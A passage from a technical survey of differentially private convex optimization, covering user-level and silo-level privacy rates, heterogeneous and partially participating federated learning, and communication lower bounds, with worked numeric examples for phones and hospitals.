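The gradual cutoff in step 3 prevents one user from determining whether many others are kept. With a sharp cutoff at 5,000 neighbours, replacing one user could lower thousands of other users' counts from 5,000 to 4,999 and remove them all. With the gradual cutoff, a change of 1 in a user's count barely affects their chance of being kept. Asi and Liu show that, once a dataset has passed the check, replacing one user changes these probabilities by at most 2 in total.

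The check in step 2 uses AboveThreshold, a standard tool that compares a series of noisy scores with a noisy threshold and stops at the first score that falls below it. The privacy loss does not grow with the number of scores that pass, because replacing one user can lower each score only slightly. The threshold's noise, which is drawn once, hides this change in all the passing scores, so only the final failure needs separate protection.

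The required number of users therefore grows with ln T instead of √T. With the theorem's constants, the running example needs several hundred users. The method can also handle non-smooth losses because it can take many steps. Asi and Liu smooth the loss by averaging it over a small ball, then take enough steps to optimise the smoothed loss accurately.

*On User-Level Private Convex Optimization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) had already removed the smoothness condition and the need for the number of users to depend on d. Asi and Liu point out that its mechanism takes more than polynomial time and has an error that grows like 1/ε^2.5. Asi and Liu were the first to attain the optimal rate for non-smooth losses in polynomial time. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

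| Result | Privacy term for L = D = 1 | Users needed | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | d/(εN√m) | √d/ε | smooth |
| Bassily and Sun | √d/(εN√m) | √d/ε | smooth |
| Ghazi and colleagues, 2023 | √d/(ε^2.5·N√m) | 1/ε | any convex |
| Asi and Liu | √d/(εN√m) | 1/ε | any convex |

### Reaching nearly linear time

For smooth losses, Asi and Liu's algorithm needs about n^1.5 gradients, or 10⁹ for the million messages. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) reduced this to about n^(9/8), or about 6 million. For non-smooth losses, it reduced the count from about n³, or 10¹⁸, to about N^(11/8)·m^(5/4), or about 100 million.

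Reducing the number of gradients to n was harder. At record level, localization needs only n gradients because it adds no noise within a phase, which is safe only because gradient steps on a smooth loss never move two models further apart. This argument fails with outlier removal, because two slightly different models can lead to different sets of remaining users, and nobody had a bound on how far apart the next step could then move the models. The linear-time version by Lowy and colleagues therefore adds noise at every step, and its error for the phones is of order 0.03.

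Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO via Robust Statistics*, solved a special case with medians. If each number in a list changes by at most some amount, so does the median, so using a median of gradients keeps two nearby models close. A median can be biased, so their algorithm uses the mean when it is close to the median and otherwise moves the mean towards the median. In several dimensions they have to work coordinate by coordinate. They also need to assume that each diagonal entry of the loss's matrix of second derivatives is at least as large as the other entries in its row combined.

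Ghazi and colleagues (2026) attain the optimal rates in nearly linear time. They use the sparse vector technique, whose basic form is AboveThreshold, inside the gradient descent loop and remove users whose gradients deviate from the rest. They also bound the sensitivity of the gradient estimates with a new analysis, so the algorithm doesn't have to make every intermediate model private.

### Why a few users are never enough

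A small group of users cannot train an accurate private model, however much data each member has, even though the sampling and privacy terms would both vanish with unlimited records per user. Leaving δ aside, replacing one user's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Replacing all N users' data, one user at a time, therefore changes it by at most a factor of e^(εN). With five users and ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.65, so the algorithm responds only weakly to the data.

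Suppose two populations have their best models at opposite ends of W. An algorithm that nearly always picks the right end for one population must pick the wrong end for the other with probability at least about e^(−εN). Levy and colleagues proved an earlier conjecture that the excess risk is at least of order e^(−εN) for every m. At ε = 1, this factor is about 0.05 for three users and negligible for 10,000.

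The parameter δ adds a requirement on the number of users when the answer could lie anywhere. A population mean could then have infinitely many possible locations, all far apart. An accurate algorithm must output each location when the data point to it. By the replacement argument, it must also output each location with probability about e^(−εN) on any other dataset, less a small amount proportional to δ. If e^(−εN) is well above δ, infinitely many outputs each have a probability above some fixed positive number, which is impossible. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan showed in 2022 that, for δ ≤ ε², no algorithm has a finite worst-case error with ln(1/δ)/(3ε) users or fewer, which is nine users in the running example.

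*User-Level Differentially Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2021) shows that a similar number of users, about ln(1/δ)/ε, is enough to learn anything that is privately learnable at all, provided each user has enough records. Ignoring constant factors, that is 28 users in the example.

### Heavy-tailed data

All the rates above assume a finite slope bound L. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, determined the optimal rate when only the second and k-th moments of the gradients have bounds, G₂ and G_k. Write u = √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) for the record-level privacy term. Up to logarithmic factors, the rate is

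D · (G₂/√n + G₂·u√m + min{G₂·√u, G_k·u^(1−1/k)}),

or DG₂ if that is smaller. The middle term is the cost of hiding a typical user, with G₂ in place of L. The last comes from rare, very large gradients and has the same form as in the record-level problem. For the phones, with k = 4 and G₂ = G₄ = 1, the three terms are 0.001, 0.0017 and 0.0015.

The last term depends on the total number of records but not on how many each user has. In the hardest case for k = 4, about 166 of the million messages have extreme gradients. With 100 messages per phone, fewer than 2% of phones contain one, and hardly any contain two, so hiding a user's extreme messages is nearly the same as hiding one message. Applying a record-level heavy-tailed method directly to the users' averages doesn't take advantage of this and gives a privacy error of 0.0046, compared with 0.0032 for the last two terms together.

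FriendlyCore alone is not accurate enough here because it discards the rare users whose averages contribute substantially to the mean. Lowy uses it only to find a rough centre, then clips all users' averages, including those FriendlyCore discarded, to a ball around that centre and adds noise to the result. The centre is not released during training and needs no noise of its own. Replacing one user moves it by only about G₂/(N√m), up to logarithmic factors, so the clipped averages shift very little.

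The theorem requires the number of users to be at least of order Λ⁶/ε, where Λ is a logarithm whose value is about 50 in the running example. This is more than ten billion users, so for realistic datasets the result describes how the error scales and does not guarantee a particular accuracy. The algorithm also needs about n² gradients. Lowy leaves open how to make it faster and what the optimal rate is for δ = 0.

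### When the server is not trusted either

Phone users may want to protect their whole message history from the server too. Lowy and Razaviyayn obtain this from their silo-level algorithm by treating each phone as an institution and giving every message a budget of ε/m. The privacy term becomes

LD · √(d ln(m/δ))/(ε√N).

For the phones, the formula gives 1.8. The excess risk can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Longer message histories don't help, because m appears only inside the logarithm. Lowy and Razaviyayn argue that this rate is optimal by treating everything on a phone as a single record. Their argument holds if a user's records may all be copies of one another, but independent records contain more information.

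For independent records, Bassily and Sun attain a better rate, up to logarithmic factors:

LD · √d/(ε√(Nm)).

This is 0.032 for the phones, the same as for a million people who each randomise one record. The error is larger than under user-level privacy with a trusted server by the usual factor of √N. In each round, a new group of users gives randomised answers about which bin a coordinate falls into, to help locate the gradients roughly. The users then clip their averages around that location and add noise scaled to L/√m. The result requires a sufficiently smooth loss and m below d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

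Training without a trusted server also requires at least about d/ε² users, or 1,000 in the example, compared with about 1/ε when the server is trusted. Bassily and Sun prove that with far fewer than d/ε² users, every algorithm with δ = 0 has a worst-case excess risk of order LD, however many records m each user holds. This is because the server needs about d bits of information about the population to find a good model, and even a user who knows the population perfectly can send only about ε² bits in a private message.

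## When participants hold different kinds of data or drop out

The silo-level rates so far assume that all records come from one distribution and that every hospital takes part in every round. But a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic see different patients, and the server can't always reach every participant.

Data are heterogeneous when each holder i has its own distribution. Let Fᵢ(w) be the expected loss on a fresh record from holder i. The usual goal is a single model with a low average loss across holders,

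F(w) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(w),

and excess risk now compares F(ŵ) with the minimum of this average. The running example is again 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each. Unless stated otherwise, the guarantee is silo-level privacy, so every hospital's messages must protect each of its records.

### Why separate training goes wrong

Suppose two hospitals want to predict an outcome y from a test result a. Their model predicts wa, with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and loss ½(wa − y)². At hospital A, test results are +1 or −1 and y always equals a. At hospital B, results vary less, between +0.32 and −0.32, and y is always 0. The expected losses are

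F_A(w) = ½(w − 1)² and F_B(w) = 0.05w².

Training separately gives w = 1 at hospital A and w = 0 at hospital B, and averaging the two models gives w = 0.5. But the average loss is lowest at w = 0.91, because an error in w raises the loss more at A, where results vary more. The averaged model has an excess risk of 0.046, and collecting more records at either hospital would not reduce it.

To communicate less often, hospitals could instead take several gradient steps on their own data between rounds of averaging. With a step size of 0.1 and 10 local steps per round, the shared model settles at 0.87. With 100 local steps it settles at 0.61, however many rounds follow. Hospitals can avoid this problem by each sending the gradient at the shared model after every step, because the average of the two gradients is the gradient of F. All the methods below do this, so each step takes a round of communication.

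### What an exponent of 4/5 costs

For identically distributed data, Lowy and Razaviyayn reached the optimal rate by using each record many times and bounding the overfitting through uniform stability. They considered this argument unavailable for heterogeneous data, so they instead made a single pass, computing every gradient from fresh records so that descent works on F directly. Because a single pass leaves few steps, they used an accelerated method, which adds momentum from earlier steps and reduces the optimization error after T rounds from order βD²/T to order βD²/T² for a β-smooth loss.

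If each hospital uses b fresh records per round, there are T = m/b rounds. Larger batches need less noise but leave fewer rounds. With L = D = 1, the optimization error and the error from noise are of order

βb²/m² and √(d ln(1/δ))/(ε√(bmN)).

For β = 1, the two are equal in the hospital example at about 770 records per batch. This allows 13 rounds, and each error is 0.006. In general, the best batch size gives a privacy term of

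(β^(1/4)·√(d ln(1/δ))/(εm√N))^(4/5).

With β = 1, the expression inside the parentheses is the privacy term for identical data. Because this term is below 1, raising it to the power 4/5 increases it, from 0.0017 to 0.0060. Getting back to 0.0017 would take five times as many records at each hospital or 25 times as many hospitals. The privacy and sampling terms are now equal at about 11 parameters instead of 360.

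For strongly convex losses, Lowy and Razaviyayn obtained a smaller gap. Their privacy term is larger than the one for identically distributed data by only a factor of √(β/λ), where λ is the minimum curvature. They left open whether the remaining gaps could be closed.

Reusing records would allow more accelerated steps, but the analysis would then have to bound overfitting again. The usual stability proof fails for accelerated steps because momentum can push two nearby models further apart. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be why Lowy and Razaviyayn applied the accelerated method with reused records only to empirical risk.

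### Phases with a growing regulariser

In 2024, Gao and colleagues removed the exponent by running the accelerated method inside localization, which trains in phases on fresh records. With 10,000 records per hospital there are 13 phases. Phase i works as follows:

1. Each hospital takes mᵢ = m/2ⁱ records that no earlier phase has used.
2. The objective is the average loss on all these records plus (λᵢ/2)‖w − wᵢ₋₁‖², where wᵢ₋₁ is the result of the previous phase.
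3. Starting at wᵢ₋₁, the server runs the accelerated method on this objective. In every round, each hospital averages the gradients of a batch, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result. The search stays within a distance of 2L/λᵢ from wᵢ₋₁.
4. The solver's output becomes wᵢ, and the regulariser for the next phase is eight times as strong.

The limit in step 3 does not exclude the minimiser, because moving beyond it would add more to the penalty than it could save in loss. In the example, λ₁ is 0.0017, and the limit has no effect until the fifth phase, when it drops to 0.29. As in the original version of localization, each phase can use the full privacy budget.

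The proof never shows that the accelerated method is stable. It considers the exact minimiser ŵᵢ of each phase's objective. Replacing one record moves ŵᵢ by at most order L/(λᵢNmᵢ), whichever solver the server uses. The solver only has to get close to ŵᵢ, and the regulariser's curvature turns a small error in the objective into a small distance, of order

L√(d ln(1/δ))/(λᵢεmᵢ√N),

up to logarithmic factors.

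The proof must still show that a stable minimiser also does well on new data. The standard argument swaps a training record for a fresh one and relies on the two being interchangeable. Gao and colleagues observe that the fresh record only has to come from the same hospital as the record it replaces, so the data need not be identically distributed across hospitals. Swapping records within each hospital in turn bounds the overfitting for the average loss F.

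The same swap should also work for distributed noisy gradient descent, whose stability bound holds regardless of where the records come from. The accelerated solver's main benefit is therefore needing fewer rounds.

From each phase to the next, the squared distance between wᵢ and ŵᵢ falls by a factor of 16 while the regulariser becomes eight times as strong, so the error that one phase passes on to the next halves. The first phases dominate the total, which is of order

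λ₁D² + L²/(λ₁n) + L²d ln(1/δ)/(λ₁ε²m²N).

In the example these terms are 0.0017, 0.0006 and 0.0017. With the best λ₁, the excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

LD · (1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εm√N)).

This is the rate for identical data, and it holds however much the hospitals' data differ. Identical data are a special case of heterogeneous data, so no algorithm covered by Lowy and Razaviyayn's lower bound can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. As before, the bound does not always cover methods that use fresh records at each stage.

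### How many rounds it takes

For smooth losses, Gao and colleagues need about

√(βD/L) · N^(1/4) · min{√m, εm/√(d ln(1/δ))}^(1/2)

rounds. With β = 1 this is 25 for the 100 hospitals, while the distributed version of noisy gradient descent takes about 83,000. The formula leaves out a logarithmic factor of about 10, so a few hundred rounds is more realistic.

Losses with corners need more rounds, and Gao and colleagues offer three ways to handle them. The first replaces the loss with its Moreau envelope, the smooth approximation described earlier. The second averages the loss over a small ball around w. The third uses subgradients, which generalise gradients to corners, and an ordinary solver instead of an accelerated one. All three attain the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. The table gives approximate counts for the hospital example, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.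 The gradient counts assume the smallest batches that the privacy analysis allows.

| Method | Rounds | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, β = 1 | 25 | 5 million |
| Corners, Moreau envelope | 600 | an inner problem for each |
| Corners, averaging over a ball | 3,400 | 60 million |
| Corners, subgradients | 1 million | 1 billion |

Gao and colleagues recommend the Moreau envelope when communication is the bottleneck and averaging over a ball when computation is.

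For smooth losses, the number of rounds may be close to the minimum. A theorem that Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 for training without privacy gives a lower bound on the number of rounds. It depends on how much the hospitals disagree at the best model w*:

ζ² = (1/N) Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(w*)‖².

The lower bound matches Gao and colleagues' number of rounds when ζ is at least of order βD. In the two-hospital example, ζ is only 0.09. With the same level of disagreement among the 100 hospitals, the lower bound would be about two rounds.

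Gao and colleagues don't claim their method is optimal in this respect. The theorem covers algorithms that leave a parameter at zero until some gradient is nonzero in that parameter, but privacy noise changes all parameters at once. The theorem's hard example also has no finite slope bound, and it needs more parameters as the number of rounds grows. They expect the first two obstacles can be overcome but consider the third serious.

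### Two gradients per record

Gao and colleagues also asked whether about n gradients are enough to reach the optimal silo-level rate. Reshef and Levy (2024) showed in *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* that they are, if the losses are sufficiently smooth. Their method uses each record once and computes two gradients for it, so the hospitals compute 2 million gradients in total. The method needs more communication, because each hospital uses one record per round and takes 10,000 rounds to get through its data.

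In round t, the server sends out a shared model xₜ, which is a weighted average of all its models so far, with more weight on recent ones. Each hospital draws an unused record z and computes

sₜ = t∇f(xₜ, z) − (t − 1)∇f(xₜ₋₁, z).

The hospital then adds sₜ to a running total qₜ. In expectation, consecutive terms cancel and leave t∇Fᵢ(xₜ), so qₜ estimates t times the current gradient. The server averages the hospitals' totals and takes a step in the opposite direction to that average.

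One record has little influence on this estimate. Because xₜ is an average over all earlier rounds, it moves by at most about 2D/t per round, and the gradient of a β-smooth loss then changes by at most 2βD/t. The length of sₜ is therefore at most

S = L + 2βD.

Replacing a record changes each later total by at most 2S. The total represents t times the gradient, so the gradient itself changes by at most 2S/t. In ordinary gradient descent without batches, a record can change the gradient estimate by 2L at any step.

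If the server is not trusted, each hospital adds Gaussian noise to its total before sending it. The noise variance is proportional to the number of rounds, since a record can affect every total from its own round onwards. If the server is trusted, it receives the exact totals, averages them and adds noise once. The guarantee then covers every model that the server broadcasts, so the hospitals are protected from one another. Apart from constants, the excess risk is

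- SD · (1/m + 1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εm√N)) with an untrusted server,
- SD · (1/m + 1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)) with a trusted server.

Neither bound depends on heterogeneity, because every hospital contributes to every step. The last two terms match the known lower bounds for silo-level and central privacy up to logarithmic factors, as long as βD is at most of order L. The 1/m term is harmless when each holder has at least as many records as there are holders, but it would make the bound useless for a million phones holding one record each.

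The method does not extend easily to losses with corners. Smoothing them with β = 500, as in the 2019 algorithm, would raise S to 1,001. The constants also matter. For logistic regression with β = 1/4, the theorems guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.035 with an untrusted server and 0.009 with a trusted one.

### When only some hospitals take part

Now suppose that only k of the N hospitals take part in each round. Heterogeneity then adds error even without privacy, because the average gradient of those present differs from the average over all. If one of the two hospitals in the earlier example drops out, the gradient at the best model is +0.09 or −0.09 instead of zero. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that, for a random group of k hospitals, the variance of the average gradient increases by at most

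((N − k)/(N − 1)) · υ²/k,

where υ² is the largest value over all models of the hospitals' average squared deviation from the overall gradient. With 20 of 100 hospitals present, the typical deviation is at most about 0.2υ.

In the bound of Gao and colleagues, k, the number of participants in each round, replaces N, the total number, so the excess risk grows by a factor of √(N/k). If 20 of 100 hospitals take part in each round, this factor is about 2.2. The absent hospitals' records are still available in later rounds, so there is no obvious reason for accuracy to suffer this much.

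Reshef and Levy (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization*, removed the factor √(N/k) for smooth losses. Their earlier method relied on each hospital updating its total in every round. A hospital that returns after an absence could compare the current model with the one from the last round it joined, but the model will have changed more since then than it would in one round, and the resulting error brings back the factor even without privacy.

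Instead, the server can keep one running total, and the hospitals that are present send only their increments sₜ. This works well with a trusted server, which adds fresh noise to the total in each round. With an untrusted server, each hospital has to add noise to its increment, and the total accumulates all of this noise. The accumulated noise pushes the model in a similar direction for many rounds, whereas fresh noise changes direction every round and largely averages out.

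The 2025 method cancels the old noise. Each hospital remembers the noise it added on its last visit, subtracts it from its next message and adds new noise. Suppose a hospital takes part in rounds 1, 4 and 9 and draws the noise values 5, −2 and 3. It sends

s₁ + 5, then s₄ − 2 − 5, then s₉ + 3 + 2.

The sums of its messages up to each visit are s₁ + 5, s₁ + s₄ − 2 and s₁ + s₄ + s₉ + 3, so only the latest noise value remains in each. Subtracting old noise doesn't expose the data, because the messages and the sums can be computed from each other and so reveal the same information. Each sum contains fresh noise, and replacing one record changes it by at most 2S.

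The noise increases each time a hospital takes part. The v-th time, the noise variance is proportional to v, so the privacy loss from that round is proportional to 1/v. Over T rounds, these losses add up to at most a multiple of 1 + ln T, and the algorithm scales the noise to keep the total within the privacy budget.

Let n = kT be the number of records used. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk with an untrusted server is

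SD · (1/T + 1/√n + √(Nd ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

A trusted server removes √N from the privacy term. When 20 of the 100 hospitals take part in each round, using all million records takes 50,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 under full participation, but the rate is the same. Heterogeneity increases only the sampling term, by at most a constant factor.

Lowy and Razaviyayn proved their silo-level lower bound for full participation. The bound also applies here, for the same restricted class of algorithms, because an absent hospital can be treated as one that sends an empty message. The new rate matches this bound up to logarithmic factors if βD is at most of order L and k is at most about √n.

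Noise cancellation saves a factor of 2.2 in the example, but the bound on the privacy term contains an extra logarithmic factor of √(2(1 + ln T)), which is 4.9 here. For logistic regression, the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 0.15. Gao and colleagues leave logarithmic factors out of their bounds, so the theorems do not show which method is more accurate for 100 hospitals.

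The privacy guarantee holds for any pattern of attendance, but the accuracy guarantee requires the server to choose the k participants uniformly at random in each round. Real absences may follow a pattern. If hospital B in the earlier example is present three times as often as hospital A, the model moves towards the minimum of ¼F_A + ¾F_B, which is at 0.77 instead of 0.91. More rounds would not remove the resulting excess risk of 0.005. If a hospital drops out permanently, its last noise also stays in the server's total, although the effect fades as the total comes to represent a larger multiple of the gradient.

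## How much participants must communicate

Participants must wait for one another in each round of training, and each bit they upload uses bandwidth. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, the distributed version of noisy gradient descent takes about 83,000 rounds, or 23 hours at one second per round. A gradient with 1,000 parameters takes up 32,000 bits at the usual 32 bits per number, so each hospital would upload about 330 megabytes in total. Rounding the numbers more coarsely reduces the bits but not the rounds. An accelerated method reduces both, and the one from Gao and colleagues takes only about 25 rounds for smooth losses, ignoring logarithmic factors.

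In *Characterizing the Accuracy-Communication-Privacy Trade-off in Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Salgia, Pavlovic and colleagues (2025) study how many bits any algorithm must communicate, regardless of how many rounds it uses. They count only uploads, which are usually the bottleneck, and assume that everyone can see every message.

### A lower bound of d² bits

Let C be the average number of bits that a participant uploads during the whole run. For D = 1 and gradients that typically differ from their mean by a distance of about 1, Salgia and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess risk is at least of order

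min{d/√(nC), 1/√m, 1/√d}.

This holds even without privacy. The middle term is the error that one participant could reach alone, and the last term comes from the construction in the proof. To reach the sampling error of 1/√n, the participants need C to be at least of order d².

With 1,000 parameters, d² is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes per hospital. If each hospital uploads 10,000 bits or fewer, the bound is 0.01, which a single hospital could match alone. At 100,000 bits the bound is 0.0032, and at a million it falls to 0.001, the sampling error.

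Salgia and colleagues state the d² requirement for participants with at least about d records each. It does not always hold when participants have fewer. For example, when d = 1,000, a million phones with one record each could run ordinary one-pass gradient descent, in which every phone uploads a single gradient. At 20 bits per number, each phone would send 20,000 bits instead of a million.

In 1987, Tsitsiklis and Luo proved a lower bound of order d on communication and conjectured one of order d². According to *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025), they could prove d² only by assuming that participants always send every bit of a number up to a given precision. The 2025 paper proves a d² bound for a related problem, in which an optimizer learns about the loss through one-bit answers.

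### One optimization problem, d estimation problems

Earlier lower bounds used a linear loss, for which a good estimate of a single mean vector is enough. About d bits per participant suffice to estimate one mean. Salgia and colleagues constructed a loss that forces the learner to estimate about d different vectors:

f(w) = α · max over i of |⟨aᵢ, w⟩ − bᵢ/√d|.

Here a₁, …, a_d are hidden perpendicular unit vectors, each bᵢ is a hidden sign, and α sets the steepness. The minimum loss is zero, at w* = (b₁a₁ + … + b_da_d)/√d. If ŵ has the wrong sign in any hidden direction, its loss is at least α/√d, so an accurate learner has to find all d signs.

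The gradient at any point comes from the largest term and equals αaᵢ or −αaᵢ for one i. Each record gives a noisy version of it. At w = 0 all the terms are equal, and the gradient reveals only a₁. To see a₂, the learner must shrink the first term by moving towards b₁a₁, which requires a reasonable estimate of a₁. The proof shows that finding all the signs is at least as hard as estimating about d/2 of the hidden vectors, each with an error no larger than its length α.

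The second step uses a known bound for estimating one mean. If N participants each use k records and B bits, the squared error is at least of order d/(NkB), as long as B is at most d. With d vectors to estimate, at least one of them gets no more than about m/d records and C/d bits per participant. Its squared error is then at least of order

d/(N · (m/d) · (C/d)) = d³/(nC).

If α² is slightly smaller than this, the learner fails, and its excess risk is of order α/√d = d/√(nC).

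This construction doesn't work for strongly convex losses. If such a loss is also smooth, each gradient step shortens the distance to the best model by a constant factor. If every step halves it, ten steps reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.001. Participants then need to send only about ln n gradients. Salgia and colleagues note that existing algorithms match the older lower bound of order d for these losses.

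### Cutting planes instead of descent

To match the d² bound, Salgia and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a cutting-plane method that Vaidya published in 1996. If g is the gradient of a convex loss at w, every better model v satisfies ⟨g, v − w⟩ ≤ 0. One gradient therefore rules out every model on one side of a plane through w, as bisection does in one dimension. Vaidya's method evaluates the gradient near a suitably defined centre of the remaining region and discards a constant fraction of the region's volume. About d ln n gradients are enough to find the best model, however flat the loss is.

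Their algorithm, CHARTER, works as follows for the hospitals:

1. Each hospital sets aside a third of its records.
2. In each of K rounds, everyone computes the centre of the remaining region.
3. Each hospital draws m/(3K) records at random from its other two thirds, ignores those it has drawn in earlier rounds, and averages the clipped gradients of the rest.
4. The hospital adds Gaussian noise, rounds each coordinate to a grid and uploads the result.
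5. The server averages the uploads and sends back the average, which determines the next cut.
6. After the last round, the hospitals use the records they set aside to estimate the loss at every centre. They add noise and round again, and the server releases the centre with the lowest average.

Uniform stability, which limited overfitting for gradient descent, is not available for cutting planes. CHARTER instead uses fresh records, so each gradient estimate is independent of the choice of centre. The hospitals draw each batch from the whole pool and ignore repeats, because drawing only from unused records would make the batches depend on one another, and the standard privacy rule for random sampling would then not apply. They draw at most half of the pool over the whole run, so enough of each batch is new.

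Quantization means rounding each coordinate to a point on a grid. With J bits per coordinate, the grid has 2^J points, and the hospital chooses randomly between the two nearest, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. If these points are 0 and 0.1, then 0.03 becomes 0.1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Each additional bit roughly halves the rounding error, so J has to grow only logarithmically with the required precision.

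At least one of the centres has a low risk, but the server does not know which, and it is not necessarily the last. Some cut must be the first to remove part of a small neighbourhood of the best model. The centre at that step must be almost as good as the removed part, apart from the error in the gradient.

The excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

1/√n + √d/(εm√N),

the silo-level rate. The introduction to the paper prints a privacy term √m times larger, but the theorem and the lower bound both give this one. The noise contains a factor ln(1/δ) instead of its square root, which is 28 instead of 5.3 in the running example.

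CHARTER also works for losses with corners, and each hospital computes at most about m/3 gradients. The hospitals' data may follow different distributions, because all gradients in a round refer to the same model. Each hospital must also work out the cuts, which takes about d³ operations for d parameters, or a billion for 1,000 parameters and 10¹⁸ for a million. Salgia and colleagues suspect that computation is a fourth quantity in the trade-off, alongside accuracy, communication and privacy.

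### Cutting planes against gradient methods

Salgia and colleagues report that the best earlier methods needed d√n communication to reach the sampling error. Gradient descent needs about √n rounds and uploads d numbers in each. The table compares the methods for a million records, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and privacy.

| Method | Numbers uploaded per participant | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
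|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | d√n | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cutting planes | d² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accelerated gradient descent, smooth losses | d·n^(1/4) | 3,200 | 32,000 |

Cutting planes have an advantage only when d is below √n, and in the running example d equals √n. The value in the last row is below d² for 1,000 parameters. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the hard loss used to prove that bound is not smooth. For logistic regression, whose loss is smooth, an accelerated method is the better choice.

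The constants make cutting planes look worse. CHARTER takes

K = (4d/γ) · ln(d√n/γ)

rounds, where γ is a constant below 1 from Vaidya's method. Even with γ = 1, this is about 4,600 rounds for 100 parameters and 55,000 for 1,000. With 100 parameters each hospital would upload at least 460,000 numbers, so the tenfold saving in the table disappears unless gradient descent has similarly large constants.

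The number of rounds also determines how much data a hospital needs. With 1,000 parameters, a hospital needs about 166,000 records for a batch of m/(3K) records to contain at least one, but the hospitals in the example have 10,000.

Coarser rounding cannot get around the need for information. Menart and Nikolov proved a bound for models with very many parameters, where d is at least of order 1/α² and α is the permitted error. If a message about a batch of gradients carries at most Γ bits, training on losses with corners takes at least about

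min{d/(α²Γ), d/log(1/α)}

gradients. The proof extends their argument for private messages. For 100 million parameters and α = 0.053, messages with one bit per parameter leave the minimum at about 360 gradients, as without compression. Messages with one bit per 100 parameters raise it to 36,000.

### How small ε has to be

The theorem for CHARTER requires ε to be below 1.5/√K. This is because the proof uses a version of the sampling rule that applies only when each round's guarantee with respect to its own batch is below 1, and that guarantee is proportional to ε√K. Since K is more than 4d, the limit is below 0.75/√d. The logarithm in K lowers it further, to about 0.022 for 100 parameters and 0.0064 for 1,000.

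These budgets are very strict. For the 100 hospitals, the silo-level privacy term is 0.0017 at ε = 1 and 0.26 at ε = 0.0064. An algorithm that satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.0064 also satisfies it at ε = 1, so one could run CHARTER at the smaller value when only ε = 1 is required, but the theorem would then guarantee little accuracy.

There is also a lower limit. Salgia and colleagues show that d² bits are optimal only for ε of at least about √(d/m), because stronger privacy might allow shorter messages. Both conditions can hold only if

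√(d/m) ≤ 1.5/√K, or m ≥ dK/2.25.

For 100 hospitals, again taking γ = 1, this means each hospital needs about 230,000 records for a model with 100 parameters and more than 30 million for one with 1,000. The proofs match only in this range, although Salgia and colleagues call their result a complete characterization of the trade-off. No one has proved whether an algorithm can reach the optimal error with about d² bits at ε = 1. Salgia and colleagues expect that a different sampling argument would remove the upper limit on ε.

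In the paper, neighbouring datasets may differ in one record at every hospital simultaneously, and the privacy term of the lower bound relies on this. But CHARTER's privacy proof treats each hospital separately, so it establishes only silo-level privacy. If one record changed at each of the 100 hospitals, the guarantee for their combined messages would be weaker by a factor of about √100. For silo-level privacy, Lowy and Razaviyayn's lower bound gives the same privacy term, though only for algorithms whose privacy loss adds up over the rounds in the standard way.

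### Strongly convex losses in a few rounds

For strongly convex and smooth losses, Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, compared four methods that differ mainly in how often the participants communicate:

- **FedSGD** is distributed noisy gradient descent. Every hospital uploads a noisy gradient in every round.
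- **FedAvg** lets each hospital train its own model for K noisy steps, and the server averages the models. This can be repeated.
- **FedHybrid** starts with one round of FedAvg and continues with FedSGD.
- **FedNewton** starts with one round of FedAvg. Each hospital then takes one noisy Newton step, which uses second derivatives as well as the gradient, and the server averages again.

FedHybrid and FedNewton are new. Auddy and colleagues measure error by the expected squared distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. They allow gradients of length √d, so the sampling error is d/n. They express the privacy budget through the ratio of noise to sensitivity, written κ above, which is 7.6 in the running example. (Their own parameter μ is 1/κ.)

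The table gives the additional error as a multiple of the sampling error, ignoring constant factors. The last column is for 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each and a model with 1,000 parameters. FedAvg runs for one round with K = ln(nd) ≈ 21 local steps.

| Method | Rounds | Additional error ÷ sampling error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | ln(nd) | κ²Nd·ln(nd)/n | 120 |
| FedHybrid | ln N | κ²Nd·ln N/n | 27 |
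| FedAvg | 1 | N²d/n + κ²NdK/n | 130 |
| FedNewton | 2 | κ²Nd/n | 6 |

These are ratios of squared distances, so a ratio of 6 means the typical distance is about 2.6 times as large as without privacy.

The first term for FedAvg is present even without privacy. A model trained on m records has a small systematic bias, of order 1/m for a fixed number of parameters. Averaging over hospitals removes random errors but leaves this bias, which is harmless only if N is at most about √(n/d), or 32 hospitals in the example. The bias arises even when all records come from the same distribution, whereas separate training failed in the earlier two-hospital example because the hospitals differed.

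FedHybrid needs fewer rounds than FedSGD because the averaged model is a good starting point. Fewer rounds also mean less noise in each gradient. The round counts in the table leave out a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss. If that curvature varies by a factor of 10, the proofs use about 1,200 rounds for FedSGD and 270 for FedHybrid.

The Newton step corrects most of the bias, and each hospital adds noise to it only once, so the final error does not grow with the number of local steps. This works only if the number of hospitals, N, is limited. When privacy is weak, N can be at most about (n/d)^(2/3), which is 100 in the example. At κ = 7.6, another condition in the theorem lowers the limit to about 12, so the theorem does not cover the figure of 6 in the table. FedSGD and FedHybrid have no such limit.

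Auddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound for κ > 1. Up to constants, a hospital with m records contributes only as much as

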